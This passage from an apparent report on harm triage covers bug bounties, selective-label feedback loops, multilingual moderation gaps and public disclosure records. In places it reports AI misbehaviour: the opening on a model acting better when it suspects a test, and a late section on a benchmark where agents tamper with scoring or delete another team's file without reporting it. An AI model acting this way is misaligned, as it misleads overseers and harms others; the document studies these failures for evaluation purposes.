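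The signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests could matter most among the problems OpenAI accepted. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good scores are a weaker guide to how it will behave at work, and OpenAI relied on such scores to approve the release. Mowshowitz makes this argument and adds that OpenAI doesn't seem to have a plan for dealing with the decline in its monitoring. He concedes that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage when they see both the model's reasoning and its actions. Nobody has a reliable fix for test awareness yet, so a company that made it a blocking failure might not be able to release anything for some time. That makes OpenAI's choice to disclose the problem understandable, but it also means that OpenAI decided which fixes to postpone partly by how difficult they were.

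Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman as saying that the company has more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and will prioritise that in upcoming releases. That work could include fixing the omissions, which make a model annoying to work with, but the priority still comes from the people who use the product.

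### Failures that outsiders report

Companies also hear about failures from outsiders, and many pay for reports through bug bounties. The terms of these programmes rank failures in advance by specifying which findings earn money.

Bug bounties usually cover security flaws in the product, such as a way to read another user's conversations. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it excluded reports about what its models said, unless they also involved a security flaw. Google started a bounty for its AI products in October 2025 and excluded jailbreaks and harmful content, which it asked people to report through the feedback tools in each product. Google reasoned that fixing such behaviour takes many reports and long-term work on the model, so paying for single examples made little sense. In March 2026 OpenAI opened another bounty for safety problems, such as attackers hijacking its agents,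 but still excluded ordinary jailbreaks.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of dangerous questions. OpenAI's questions covered biology and chemistry, and Anthropic's covered weapons of mass destruction. The bounties thus follow the same order of priority as the frameworks. Someone who finds that a chatbot demeans disabled job applicants can report it through a feedback button but isn't paid.

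Bounty hunters normally learn whether the company accepted their report. People who press a feedback button rarely hear anything, so they can't tell whether the company fixed the problem, disagreed that it was one, or never read the message. OpenAI's biology bounty required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement, so even a successful reporter could not tell the public what had gone wrong. That is a sensible precaution when the report contains a recipe for a pathogen, but it would be much harder to justify for most other failures.

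Software security handles rejected reports better than AI development does. If a project such as curl refuses to assign a CVE to a reported flaw, the reporter can appeal to a body that can overrule the project, but there is no comparable body to appeal to when an AI developer decides that a harmful answer is acceptable.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes borrowing more of this system. It recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, so that a developer can reproduce the problem and see who it might hurt. It also recommends that developers accept reports of a much broader range of flaws and promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, but at present a reporter may tell only one developer. The paper therefore proposes a shared centre that would pass each report to every company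 it concerns.

Legal protection seems the easiest proposal to defend, since it costs developers little and the people most likely to notice a neglected harm are often ordinary users who can't afford a lawyer. Accepting more kinds of flaws would be more expensive, because a bounty for any harmful answer would attract people who can produce thousands of them with another model. A shared centre would have the same problem on a larger scale. It would need staff, a budget and a rule for which reports to pass on first, and if developers paid for it, they would have some influence over that rule too.

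## Why neglected categories stay out of sight

Triage systems learn mostly from findings that somebody has already examined. A reviewer's verdict on a post, or a recorded attack on a software flaw, becomes a label that helps train the next version of the ranking. A category that reviewers seldom examine therefore produces few labels. If the organisation treats a lack of recorded harm as a lack of harm, that category seems safe, and the next version of the ranking places it even lower.

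Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) first described it, using bail as an example. A court can find out whether a defendant will miss the next hearing only if the judge grants bail, so the defendants with known outcomes aren't a random sample of all defendants. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) points out that the same problem affects tests of new AI systems, because the test data come from the decisions that the developers hope to improve. Selective labels create a feedback loop when the ranking also determines what people examine next.

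### From an uneven split to no reviews

Suppose a platform's software flags posts in English and Amharic, and 10% of the flagged posts in each language are real threats. The platform can review 100 posts per round and starts with 80 in English and 20 in Amharic. Reviewers find about 8 threats in English and 2 in Amharic. If the platform assigns the next round to the language where they found more threats, all 100 reviews go to English. Reviewers then find about 10 threats in English and none in Amharic, so Amharic now looks safe because no one reviewed its posts.

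Dividing finds by reviews would have prevented this mistake after the first round, since 8 out of 80 and 2 out of 20 are both 10%. It doesn't help after the second round, because 0 finds in 0 reviews provide no evidence.

Less crude rules can also go wrong. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that uses its own crime records to decide where to patrol. The model represents the records as balls in an urn, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day an officer draws a ball, visits the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

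Even if the two districts have the same crime rate, one ends up with more patrols than the other. The long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, which depends only on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. If the platform followed this rule and started from its 8 and 2 finds, English would end up with 80% of the reviews on average, and Amharic would have only about a 2% chance of getting half or more. Small differences in the true rates make the split more uneven. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the district with 11% eventually gets practically all the patrols.

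Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. Patrols assigned in proportion to drug use would have gone to the busier of two districts 56.7% of the time, but the model ended up sending all of them there. The simulation had only one officer and two districts, so it shows how the loop works but not how strong it is in a real police force.

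Calls from residents weaken the loop, because they come from both districts regardless of where the police patrol. Suppose the true crime rates are 5% and 15%, and calls count as much as crimes that officers discover. Under the paper's formula, the quieter district then gets about 18% of the patrols, when its fair share is 25%. That is much better than nothing, but it assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate. User reports play a similar role in moderation, but they do little for people who have stopped reporting.

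### Attacks that no sensor records

EPSS, the score that predicts which software flaws attackers will exploit, is trained on recorded attacks. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the data behind its third version. Between July 2016 and December 2022, detection devices and decoy machines run by the researchers' partners recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all those published.

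Most of these devices detect an attack by its signature, a pattern that somebody has to write in advance. They typically sit where an organisation's network meets the internet, so they are less likely to detect attacks on factory controls, cars or medical devices. Jacobs and colleagues, for example, think it unlikely that their data would ever contain an attack on a flaw in the keyless entry system of certain cars.

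CERT/CC (2022), a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, reported in a review of the second version of EPSS that only about 10% of CVEs had a signature. The sensors could not have recorded an attack on the other 90%. This gap probably matters less than its size suggests, because security companies have good reason to write signatures first for the flaws they expect attackers to use. But they also write them with their own customers in mind, who the reviewer guessed were mainly mid-sized, English-speaking offices in North America. The review advised against relying on EPSS to protect operational networks in health care, manufacturing or infrastructure.

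The feedback loop is weaker here than in policing because EPSS scores don't decide where the sensors are. The loop would close if the people who write detection signatures used the scores to choose which flaws to cover. That is plausible, but neither account contains evidence of it. Without a closed loop, a blind spot can last for years but won't necessarily grow.

Other records of attacks also have gaps. In *Expected Exploitability*, Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021) tested 12 sources of evidence about exploits and found that every one was skewed towards or away from certain products or types of flaw. One security company's data had no Linux exploits because the company didn't cover Linux. The researchers' statistical correction kept predictions nearly as accurate when evidence for about 20% of exploits was missing, but correcting for a category with almost no evidence is much harder.

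Better models don't necessarily fix this. In June 2026, Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a version that raised the model's score for ranking exploited flaws above others from 0.514 to 0.633, where 1 is perfect. The company presumably counted a flaw as exploited only if someone had recorded an attack. If so, the test misses the same unrecorded attacks as the training data, and a hospital can't tell from the higher score whether EPSS is now better at predicting attacks on its equipment.

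### Languages that the software reads badly

For *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026), Sabadin, Harding and Kingston tested five openly available systems in eleven languages. They used sentences that native-speaking experts had written or checked. Some were implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. Others were harmless but looked similar, such as a sentence that quotes hate speech to condemn it.

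The table gives results for two guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. Mandarin had the highest miss rate of the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Mandarin | 24.3% | 23.0% | 5.7% | 61.2% |
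| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

If Qwen3Guard chose which posts reviewers saw, they would see 91% of the implicit hate in English but 23% of that in romanised Hindi. If both languages contained equal amounts, reviewers would record about four times as much in English, and those records could train the next model. Qwen3Guard also flagged fewer harmless sentences in romanised Hindi than in any other language, so a platform that tracked only wrongful removals would conclude that it treated Hindi speakers best.

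A larger model mostly helped in languages where the smaller one already did well. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The large version of Qwen3Guard averaged 0.81 in nine languages, compared with 0.65 for the small version. In Arabic the large version scored 0.59 and the small one 0.55, and in romanised Hindi both scored 0.54. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi on a comparable measure, so the sentences were understandable.

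The gaps are too large to be due to chance. The share of hate that the large Qwen3Guard missed was 68.6 percentage points higher in its worst language than in its best. In a test this small, chance would have produced a gap of about 23.5 points even if the model treated all languages equally. However, both guard models were built to judge requests to a chatbot, not social media posts. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston all work for or advise Tuteliq, which develops detection systems, so they also have an interest in showing that existing ones fall short. They didn't test Tuteliq's products, and anyone can repeat their tests with the same public sentences.

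These tests can't show that a shortage of reviews caused the gaps. PolyGuard's training data included Arabic and Hindi, so some data in a language is evidently not enough to prevent them. An older toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi, but it also flagged 57.7% of the harmless sentences.

Weak moderation in a language can have terrible consequences. Sabadin and colleagues cite a Facebook-commissioned assessment that found the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's systems failed to detect and respond properly to posts against Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia.

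A shortage of raters can leave a language neglected even if the software treats every language alike. X publishes a Community Note, a correction written by users, only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings and found that X published 7.76% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.85% of all notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, so recruiting more Greek raters would probably help more than changing the rule. Hindi was the only language that stayed below the overall rate after the adjustment, so something other than a shortage of ratings must be keeping its rate low.

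### Keeping a category in view

The platform in the example could reserve 20 of its 100 reviews for random checks, 10 in each language, and use the other 80 for English posts. In one round, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that the 10 Amharic checks would find no threats. Over ten rounds, that chance falls to about 1 in 38,000 (0.9^100). Rarer harms take longer to find. If only 1% of the Amharic posts were threats, there would still be a 37% chance of finding none after ten rounds.

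The reserve leaves English with 90 reviews instead of 100, so reviewers catch about one fewer English threat per round and one more Amharic threat. The total stays at 10, so the reserve only changes who is protected. In practice the total would fall, because a useful ranking puts likely threats first. If 30% of the top-ranked posts were threats, the 20 random checks would find 2 threats where ranked reviews would have found 6, and the platform would catch 26 per round instead of 30. The loss would be smaller if the random checks replaced only reviews of the lowest-ranked posts among the 100.

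Another remedy is to guarantee each category a minimum amount of review time. Reviewers can use it on the worst-looking posts in the category, which catches more harm than random checks but can't reveal what the software misses. Meta's old fixed shares of reviewers adapted too slowly, but a small minimum would avoid much of that problem if the remaining review time could move between categories.

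Ranking algorithms can also explore, which means choosing some items for what their labels will teach. The Meta system that Avadhanula and colleagues describe did this by adding a bonus to each classifier's weight:

Bonus = noise × √(log(1/δ) / Σ(risk score²))

The sum covers posts that people have reviewed, so the bonus shrinks as reviews accumulate. Noise is how far the severity of those posts varied from the prediction, and δ is a fixed setting. If the first few reviewed posts are all harmless, the predicted severity and the noise are both zero, and so is the bonus. With a harm rate of 10%, the first ten reviewed posts would all be harmless 35% of the time, and the classifier would then stop sending similar posts to reviewers. Meta may well have guarded against this, but the system explored only among posts that some classifier had flagged, so it could not discover hate that every classifier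 missed.

*Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (Garcelon, Avadhanula and colleagues, 2021) proposes choosing all the posts at random in some rounds and using only those rounds to calibrate the classifiers. Posts selected by a ranking tend to have scores that are too high by chance, which distorts the calibration. The paper proves that the total shortfall, compared with a system that knew the right calibration from the start, grows no faster than about the two-thirds power of the number of rounds. At that rate, eight times as many rounds bring four times the shortfall, so the average shortfall per round halves. The proof assumes that each classifier relates to true severity in the same way for every post, but the results for Arabic and Hindi suggest that this isn't true of real classifiers.

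Ensign and colleagues correct the records instead. If police spend 90% of their time in one district, their method discards 90% of the crimes officers discover there and 10% of those discovered in the other. In their simulations, patrols then settled into roughly the same proportions as the true crime rates. This takes little work because it changes only the data that go into the system, but it works only if police visit both districts at least occasionally.

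None of these methods works if the reviewers can't recognise the harm. If 100 random checks of Amharic content include 10 threats and reviewers spot only 3, the platform will have what looks like solid evidence that Amharic is safer than English. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to people who speak the language, but speaking it may not be enough. They cite research in which annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, which is a good reason to include members of the targeted group among the reviewers. Such reviewers won't always agree either. In the French test, native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful.

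### Does the reserve waste effort?

An IT manager might object that reserved capacity goes to items that are low on the list for good reason. This objection is strong for patching. Jacobs and colleagues found that the 15% of flaws with the highest EPSS scores included 90.4% of those on which sensors then detected attacks, and that 24.1% of the flaws in this group were attacked. These figures imply that sensors detected attacks on only about 1 in 230 of the remaining flaws, so a team that patched a random selection of these would nearly always be fixing flaws with no detected attacks.

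A team can investigate low-ranked flaws without patching them. *FORGE* (2026) describes AI agents that tried to exploit known flaws in a laboratory, at about $1.50 per flaw. They succeeded about equally often whether the EPSS score was high or low. This is consistent with EPSS, which predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw rather than whether they could, but it means that a low score is no sign that a flaw is hard to exploit. Testing a random sample of 1,000 low-scoring flaws would cost about $1,500. To find out whether anyone is attacking hospital equipment, somebody would have to put sensors in hospitals, which would cost more but address the blind spot directly.

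The objection is weaker in moderation, where a random check produces a label and also lets the platform remove the post if it is harmful. The reserve also doesn't have to stay the same size. If 100 random checks by competent reviewers find nothing, the true rate of harm is probably below 3%, since a rate of 3% would produce that result only about 5% of the time. For spam, that would be a good reason to cut the reserve to a few checks per round, kept in case spammers change their methods. For incitement to violence, a rate of 3% would still be alarming, so the platform should keep looking.

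## Testing for neglect with public records

Random checks are a good way to find neglect, but only the organisation that runs the queue can make them. Outsiders have to work from what it publishes, such as the dates it received reports and fixed flaws. If those records are complete enough, outsiders can test whether one category of flaw gets less repair than others that do comparable harm.

### The steps, in order

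The tester first lists harms without looking at the company's list, because someone who starts from the company's categories will easily overlook the harms they leave out. Complaints, court cases and interviews with the people at risk are good sources. The tester should also decide at this stage which categories to compare. Anyone who tests 20 categories at the usual 5% level can expect about one to look neglected or favoured by chance, even if the company treats them all alike.

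Next, the tester matches the company's published categories to the harms on the list. Some harms will have no category, and others will share one. If a platform files threats from violent ex-partners under bullying, along with playground insults, its figures for bullying can't show how it handles the threats. A missing category is worth reporting, but it doesn't prove neglect, since the company may deal with the harm under another name.

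For each report, the tester then notes when it arrived, when somebody first replied, when a fix came out (if one did), how severe it was and who rated it. Companies revise their records, so it helps to save dated copies.

With these data, the tester can take reports of equal severity and compare the share fixed within a set time, such as 90 days, across categories. But the company's severity ratings may undervalue a category. To check this, independent raters score a random sample from each category without seeing the company's rating or whether anyone fixed the flaw. They can usually still tell the type of flaw from its description. Some of the raters should be people exposed to the harm.

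The sample can't be tiny, because honest raters often disagree. Suppose the difference between the company's score and the new one has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across flaws, on a 10-point scale. With 50 reports in each category, a gap of up to about 0.6 points between the categories could easily be chance.

If a gap in repair remains, the tester looks for other explanations. One category may be harder to fix, its maintainers may be overworked, or many of its reports may be new.

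### A gap of 40 points

Suppose developers fix 120 of 200 reports in category A within 90 days, or 60%, but only 8 of 40 in category B, or 20%. The gap is 40 percentage points, and its margin of error is:

- Standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.2 × 0.8/40) = 0.072
- 95% interval = 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.072, or roughly 26 to 54 points

Chance is therefore a poor explanation if the reports are independent, but they may not be. If 30 of the 40 reports in B concern one project whose only maintainer was ill, B has closer to 11 independent observations than 40, and the true interval is much wider.

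Severity could also account for the whole gap, as in this breakdown of the same reports:

| Company's severity rating | Fixed in A | Fixed in B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 120 of 150 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Low | 0 of 50 | 0 of 30 |

Here developers treat the two categories identically at each level of severity, and B does worse only because most of its reports are rated low. Now suppose independent raters agree with the company about A but rate 20 of the 30 low-rated reports in B as high. By their ratings, developers would have fixed 8 of 30 severe reports in B, or 27%, compared with 80% in A. The neglect would then come from the company's severity ratings, so a comparison that relied on those ratings would miss it.

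If 20 of the reports in B are only 30 days old and still unfixed, it would be unfair to count them as failures. Of the 20 that have had the full 90 days, developers fixed 8, or 40%. The gap with A shrinks to 20 points, with an interval from about −3 to 43, so chance could now explain it.

The simplest rule is to count only reports that have had the full 90 days, whether or not anyone has fixed them. Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, also uses the newer reports. Suppose developers made four of the eight fixes in the first 30 days and four later. Of the 40 reports, 36 went their first 30 days without a fix. Of the 16 older reports still open at that point, 12 remained open at 90 days. The estimated share still open at 90 days is 36/40 × 12/16, or 67.5%, so the estimated repair rate is 32.5%. This assumes that, after day 30, developers will fix the newer reports at the same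 rate as the older ones.

Comparing the average time to a fix without counting open reports would be a mistake. If developers fix a few easy reports in B within days and ignore the rest, B will look fast. Rejected and withdrawn reports are harder to classify, so a careful tester would run the comparison twice, once counting them as failures and once leaving them out. If the two results differ, the reasons for rejection matter more than the rate.

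Dates of first replies can help distinguish hard fixes from ignored reports. If a problem is hard to fix, one would expect developers to reply promptly and then work on it for a long time, whereas ignored reports get no reply. Outside engineers could also estimate how much work each fix would take, without knowing which reports developers had fixed.

Comparing A and B within the same projects, where the same people handle both, tests whether a shortage of maintainers explains the gap. If the gap disappears there, the maintainers probably aren't favouring A. Researchers would then need to ask why the projects with most of the B reports have so few people. B would still get less repair than comparable harms, but a funder's choice might be the cause.

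### What Anthropic's ledger proves

Anthropic's disclosure ledger is detailed enough for some of this testing. The company publishes a hash commitment for each flaw it has reported or plans to report to a maintainer. A hash is a short string that a fixed calculation produces from a document. Changing one character of the document produces a completely different hash, and nobody can in practice work backwards from the hash to the document.

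Anthropic (2026) calculates each hash from a file that includes the project, the type of bug, a description, the steps to reproduce it, and the severity ratings that Claude and the outside firm had given by then. When the waiting period ends, Anthropic normally publishes the file, and anyone can then recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

A match proves that the file hasn't changed since Anthropic published the hash, so the company can't quietly lower Claude's original rating after a maintainer disagrees with it, or turn a vague suspicion into a precise discovery. The flaw may still not be real, the ledger may be incomplete, and the commitment date may be wrong, since it comes from Anthropic's own records and could be earlier than the day the company calculated the hash. Outsiders who save copies of the ledger can at least show that an entry existed by a certain day.

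Anthropic never removes a hash, so outsiders can count the entries it withdraws. But if it withdraws an entry before publishing the details, they can see only the hash and the date. A large number of withdrawals isn't necessarily suspicious, because editing a finding's details also creates a new entry and retires the old one.

The biggest obstacle to testing for neglect is that the type of bug stays secret while a report is open. Once Anthropic has sent a report, the ledger shows its status and severity ratings, but the project and type of bug appear only after the waiting period. Outsiders can therefore compare repair rates by severity straight away, but not yet by type of bug.

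Published findings alone could make repair rates look too high. One passage in Anthropic's disclosure policy sets a target of publishing after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is sooner, so flaws that are patched quickly may appear first. A better test would take every report Anthropic sent in a given month and wait until all their details were public.

By 2 November, Anthropic had listed 95 of the 230 CVEs from its programme. Of these, 65 (68%) were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, and 37 came from three projects: wolfSSL, FreeRDP and LibreOffice. The high share of memory errors could mean that the programme is neglecting other kinds of flaw, such as mistakes about who may see which records, but it could also arise because memory errors are common in older programming languages and many cause a crash that makes them easy to confirm.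 Because so many of the CVEs came from three projects, differences in repair rates could also reflect those teams' working habits.

Severity is easier to examine. Anthropic compares Claude's ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings on the ledger.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (302) | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
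| High (1,128) | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium (404) | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low (34) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms agreed on 88% of the ratings. The firms lowered 169 and raised 56. Of the 438 findings Claude had rated medium or low, the firms rated 38 (9%) high or critical. This gives some idea of how often Claude underrates a flaw, which the checks published in May could not do. But the 438 weren't a random sample of Claude's medium and low ratings, so the true share could be quite different.

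The firms confirmed 96% of Claude's high and critical ratings in this table as at least high. In May, the figure was only 69% among findings that turned out to be real flaws. Claude may have improved, but the ledger may also be missing many of the flaws Claude overrated, because Anthropic prioritizes severe findings when reporting.

The firms' ratings aren't quite the blind check described above either. Anthropic doesn't say whether the firms see Claude's rating before choosing their own, and people who see a number first tend to stay close to it. The firms also consider each project's own severity rules, which Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw. Anthropic says this is why the firms' ratings tend to be lower than Claude's.

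In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity, an outsider, found that the ledger in June lacked a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had named when it announced the programme. Ten other findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication. Some patches predated Anthropic's reports, perhaps because maintainers had found the same flaws independently, so a tester shouldn't count them as responses to Anthropic.

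Garrity also objected that Anthropic publishes severity ratings without the CVSS answers behind them. When Claude and a firm rate a flaw differently, nobody can tell without those answers whether they disagree about how easy an attack is or about how much harm it would do. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but anyone can repeat these checks. The missing FreeBSD flaw was on Anthropic's list by November.

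Checking for known flaws works only if somebody else has found them. It can't reveal neglect in projects that Anthropic never scanned or among candidates that nobody has reviewed, which are most of the programme's candidates.

### YouTube's two recall figures

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to log each moderation action they take against content or an account in a public database, and to publish regular reports with totals and measures of how accurate their moderation software is. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the database entries and reports of eight platforms for the second half of 2025, the first period in which the reports had a standard format.

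YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for user content and 0.9996 for advertisements. Taken literally, its software catches 15 of every 10,000 rule-breaking user posts and 9,996 of every 10,000 rule-breaking ads. That would look like extreme neglect of ordinary users, but Trujillo and colleagues caution that they can't establish the causes of such discrepancies from the reported data.

The other published figures offer a way to check whether the two numbers measure the same thing. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, and precision is the share of flagged items that really break the rules. If all three measures come from one set of items, they determine how much of that set broke the rules:

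Share breaking the rules = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

For YouTube's user content, accuracy was 0.9892 and precision 0.8635, so the formula gives 0.0108/0.9987, or about 1.1%. The same calculation for the other platforms gives a remarkable range. (It doesn't work for Facebook and Instagram, which reported an accuracy of 1, apparently after rounding.)

| Platform | Reported recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
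|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.87 | 7% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.9996 | 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.93 | 74% |
| X | 0.9865 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.95 | over 100%, which is impossible |

It is hard to believe that 59% of YouTube's ads or 96% of TikTok's videos break the rules. These companies probably measured recall on already flagged items, most of which are violations. A system can have excellent recall on such a set and still miss most of the harm on the platform, because the test leaves out posts that were never flagged. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items. They might be averages over different countries or systems, and averaging could distort the other rows too.

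Different definitions therefore probably explain much of YouTube's gap, though nobody can tell how much. Some of the gap may be real, because platforms generally check ads before they run and can't practically do the same for every comment. To settle this, Google would have to publish how it chose the items in each test and what it counted as a catch.

By the reported figures, YouTube's software is highly accurate on user content but misses nearly all of the items that break the rules. In a million items, about 10,800 would break the rules and the software would catch 16 of them. Software that flagged nothing would be almost exactly as accurate, because nearly 99% of the items are harmless.

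The rules require platforms to report the measures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which should help show whether software neglects small languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language.

Another way to check a platform's figures is to compare the database with the reports. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) proposed a systematic comparison in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*. They point out that it shows whether the two agree, not whether either is true, because the platform writes both. Checking whether they are true requires the platform's own data, usually obtained through a legal right of access.

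Platforms' own reports and the database often disagree badly. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database has only about 170,000 of them. For ads, the two totals are nearly the same. The database lists about 1.76 million Snapchat actions that followed notices of illegal content from the public, whereas Snapchat's report lists 2,961. A reader could draw opposite conclusions from the two records about how Snapchat responds to such notices.

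The repair-rate test above wouldn't be possible even if the records agreed perfectly. The database covers only actions, so it has no entry for a threat that someone reported and the platform left up. It also doesn't include the posts themselves, so independent raters can't judge how severe the removed material was.

### One failure, twenty models

An outsider can also measure a failure directly, without using a company's records. On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own tests of AI models. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

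*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system or crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

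OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came last of the 20 models, at 62.8%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%), so the exact order near the top is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom.

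These results help test one rival explanation for neglect, that nobody knew how to prevent cheating. Several companies have cut the rate below 10%, so xAI can't easily claim this. It may still have fewer safety staff or a different approach to training, and a score doesn't show whether it tried. Repeating the test on successive models gives the closest thing to a repair rate. Anthropic's cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5.

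Cheating rates depend heavily on what the tester counts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares audits of cheating on hacking tasks. Two earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, while a new one found it in 37.1% of successful runs. In the new audit, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so the same results can be reported as cheating in 37% of passes or in about 15% of all attempts. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating by all five models it tested. Comparing models on one test is much safer than comparing rates from different tests.

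The cheating scores alone don't show that Google cares less about safety than OpenAI does, because a company that does well on one kind of failure may do badly on another. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions in the material an agent reads.

Gray Swan has interests of its own. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reports that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter leads the safety committee of OpenAI's board. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, adds that this committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. Kolter therefore helps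 decide on releases at the company whose model came first in his own firm's test.

That is too close by a strict standard. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators working inside AI companies should have no other significant commercial business with them. Gray Swan ran these tests from outside, so the letter doesn't strictly apply, but its reasoning does. Testers can also publish the size of their financial ties. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the nonprofit evaluator's 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and another 6% from donations by OpenAI employees.

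None of this shows that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI. Anthropic's models also did well, and Gray Swan publishes its results for each model and environment. But it keeps the test items private so that developers can't train their models on them, and this also means outsiders can't run the same test. A tester without these ties could write new scenarios for the same kind of cheating and check whether the models rank in the same order.

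## Getting access to the records companies hold

Published data rarely show why a company ranked one harm above another, but its internal records often would. The list of records to request would be much the same for a security team, a social network or an AI developer.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Severity table | How bad the company considers each kind of harm compared with the others |
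| Weights and thresholds | What raises a finding's score, and how high the score must be before the system acts |
| Dated log of changes, with reasons | Whether the ranking changed after a complaint, a fine or a fall in revenue |
| Exception lists | Who or what escapes the usual rules, and on what grounds |
| Capacity for each queue | How many hours of work each kind of harm gets, and how long findings wait |
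| Random sample of low-ranked findings | What the system leaves until last or never reaches |

A random sample of unreviewed posts matters because a company may not rank harms in practice the way its severity table implies. Suppose a platform's reviewers catch 60,000 severe threats in a month, and a million posts rank too low in the queue to be reviewed. Independent raters read a random 500 of those posts and find ten severe threats. That is 2%, or about 20,000 in the whole million, so the reviewers caught 60,000 of about 80,000 severe threats, a recall of 75%. With only ten threats in the sample, the true number missed could be from about 10,000 to 36,000, which puts recall between roughly 62% and 86%. Repeating this for each language would show whether the platform neglects one of them. The raters should draw the sample themselves, since a company could pick 500 harmless posts.

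The change log is the best evidence of motive. A company could have several reasons for a 95% threshold, but an entry recording who raised it, when and why would rule some out.

### What European law opens up

The European Union's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines that average more than 45 million monthly users. Each company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year. It must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish both reports, though it may remove confidential information.

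The auditors mostly test the company's own list of risks. The Act sets broad headings, such as illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, gender-based violence and the protection of minors. Under each heading, the company decides which dangers to analyse and how severe they are, and the auditor checks whether it did this diligently. A platform could write at length about gender-based violence without considering threats from violent ex-partners, and an auditor who started from the platform's document might not notice. An auditor may object to such a gap, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. Regulators can reject the company's assessment, as the European Commission did in its preliminary finding on Meta's scam ads.

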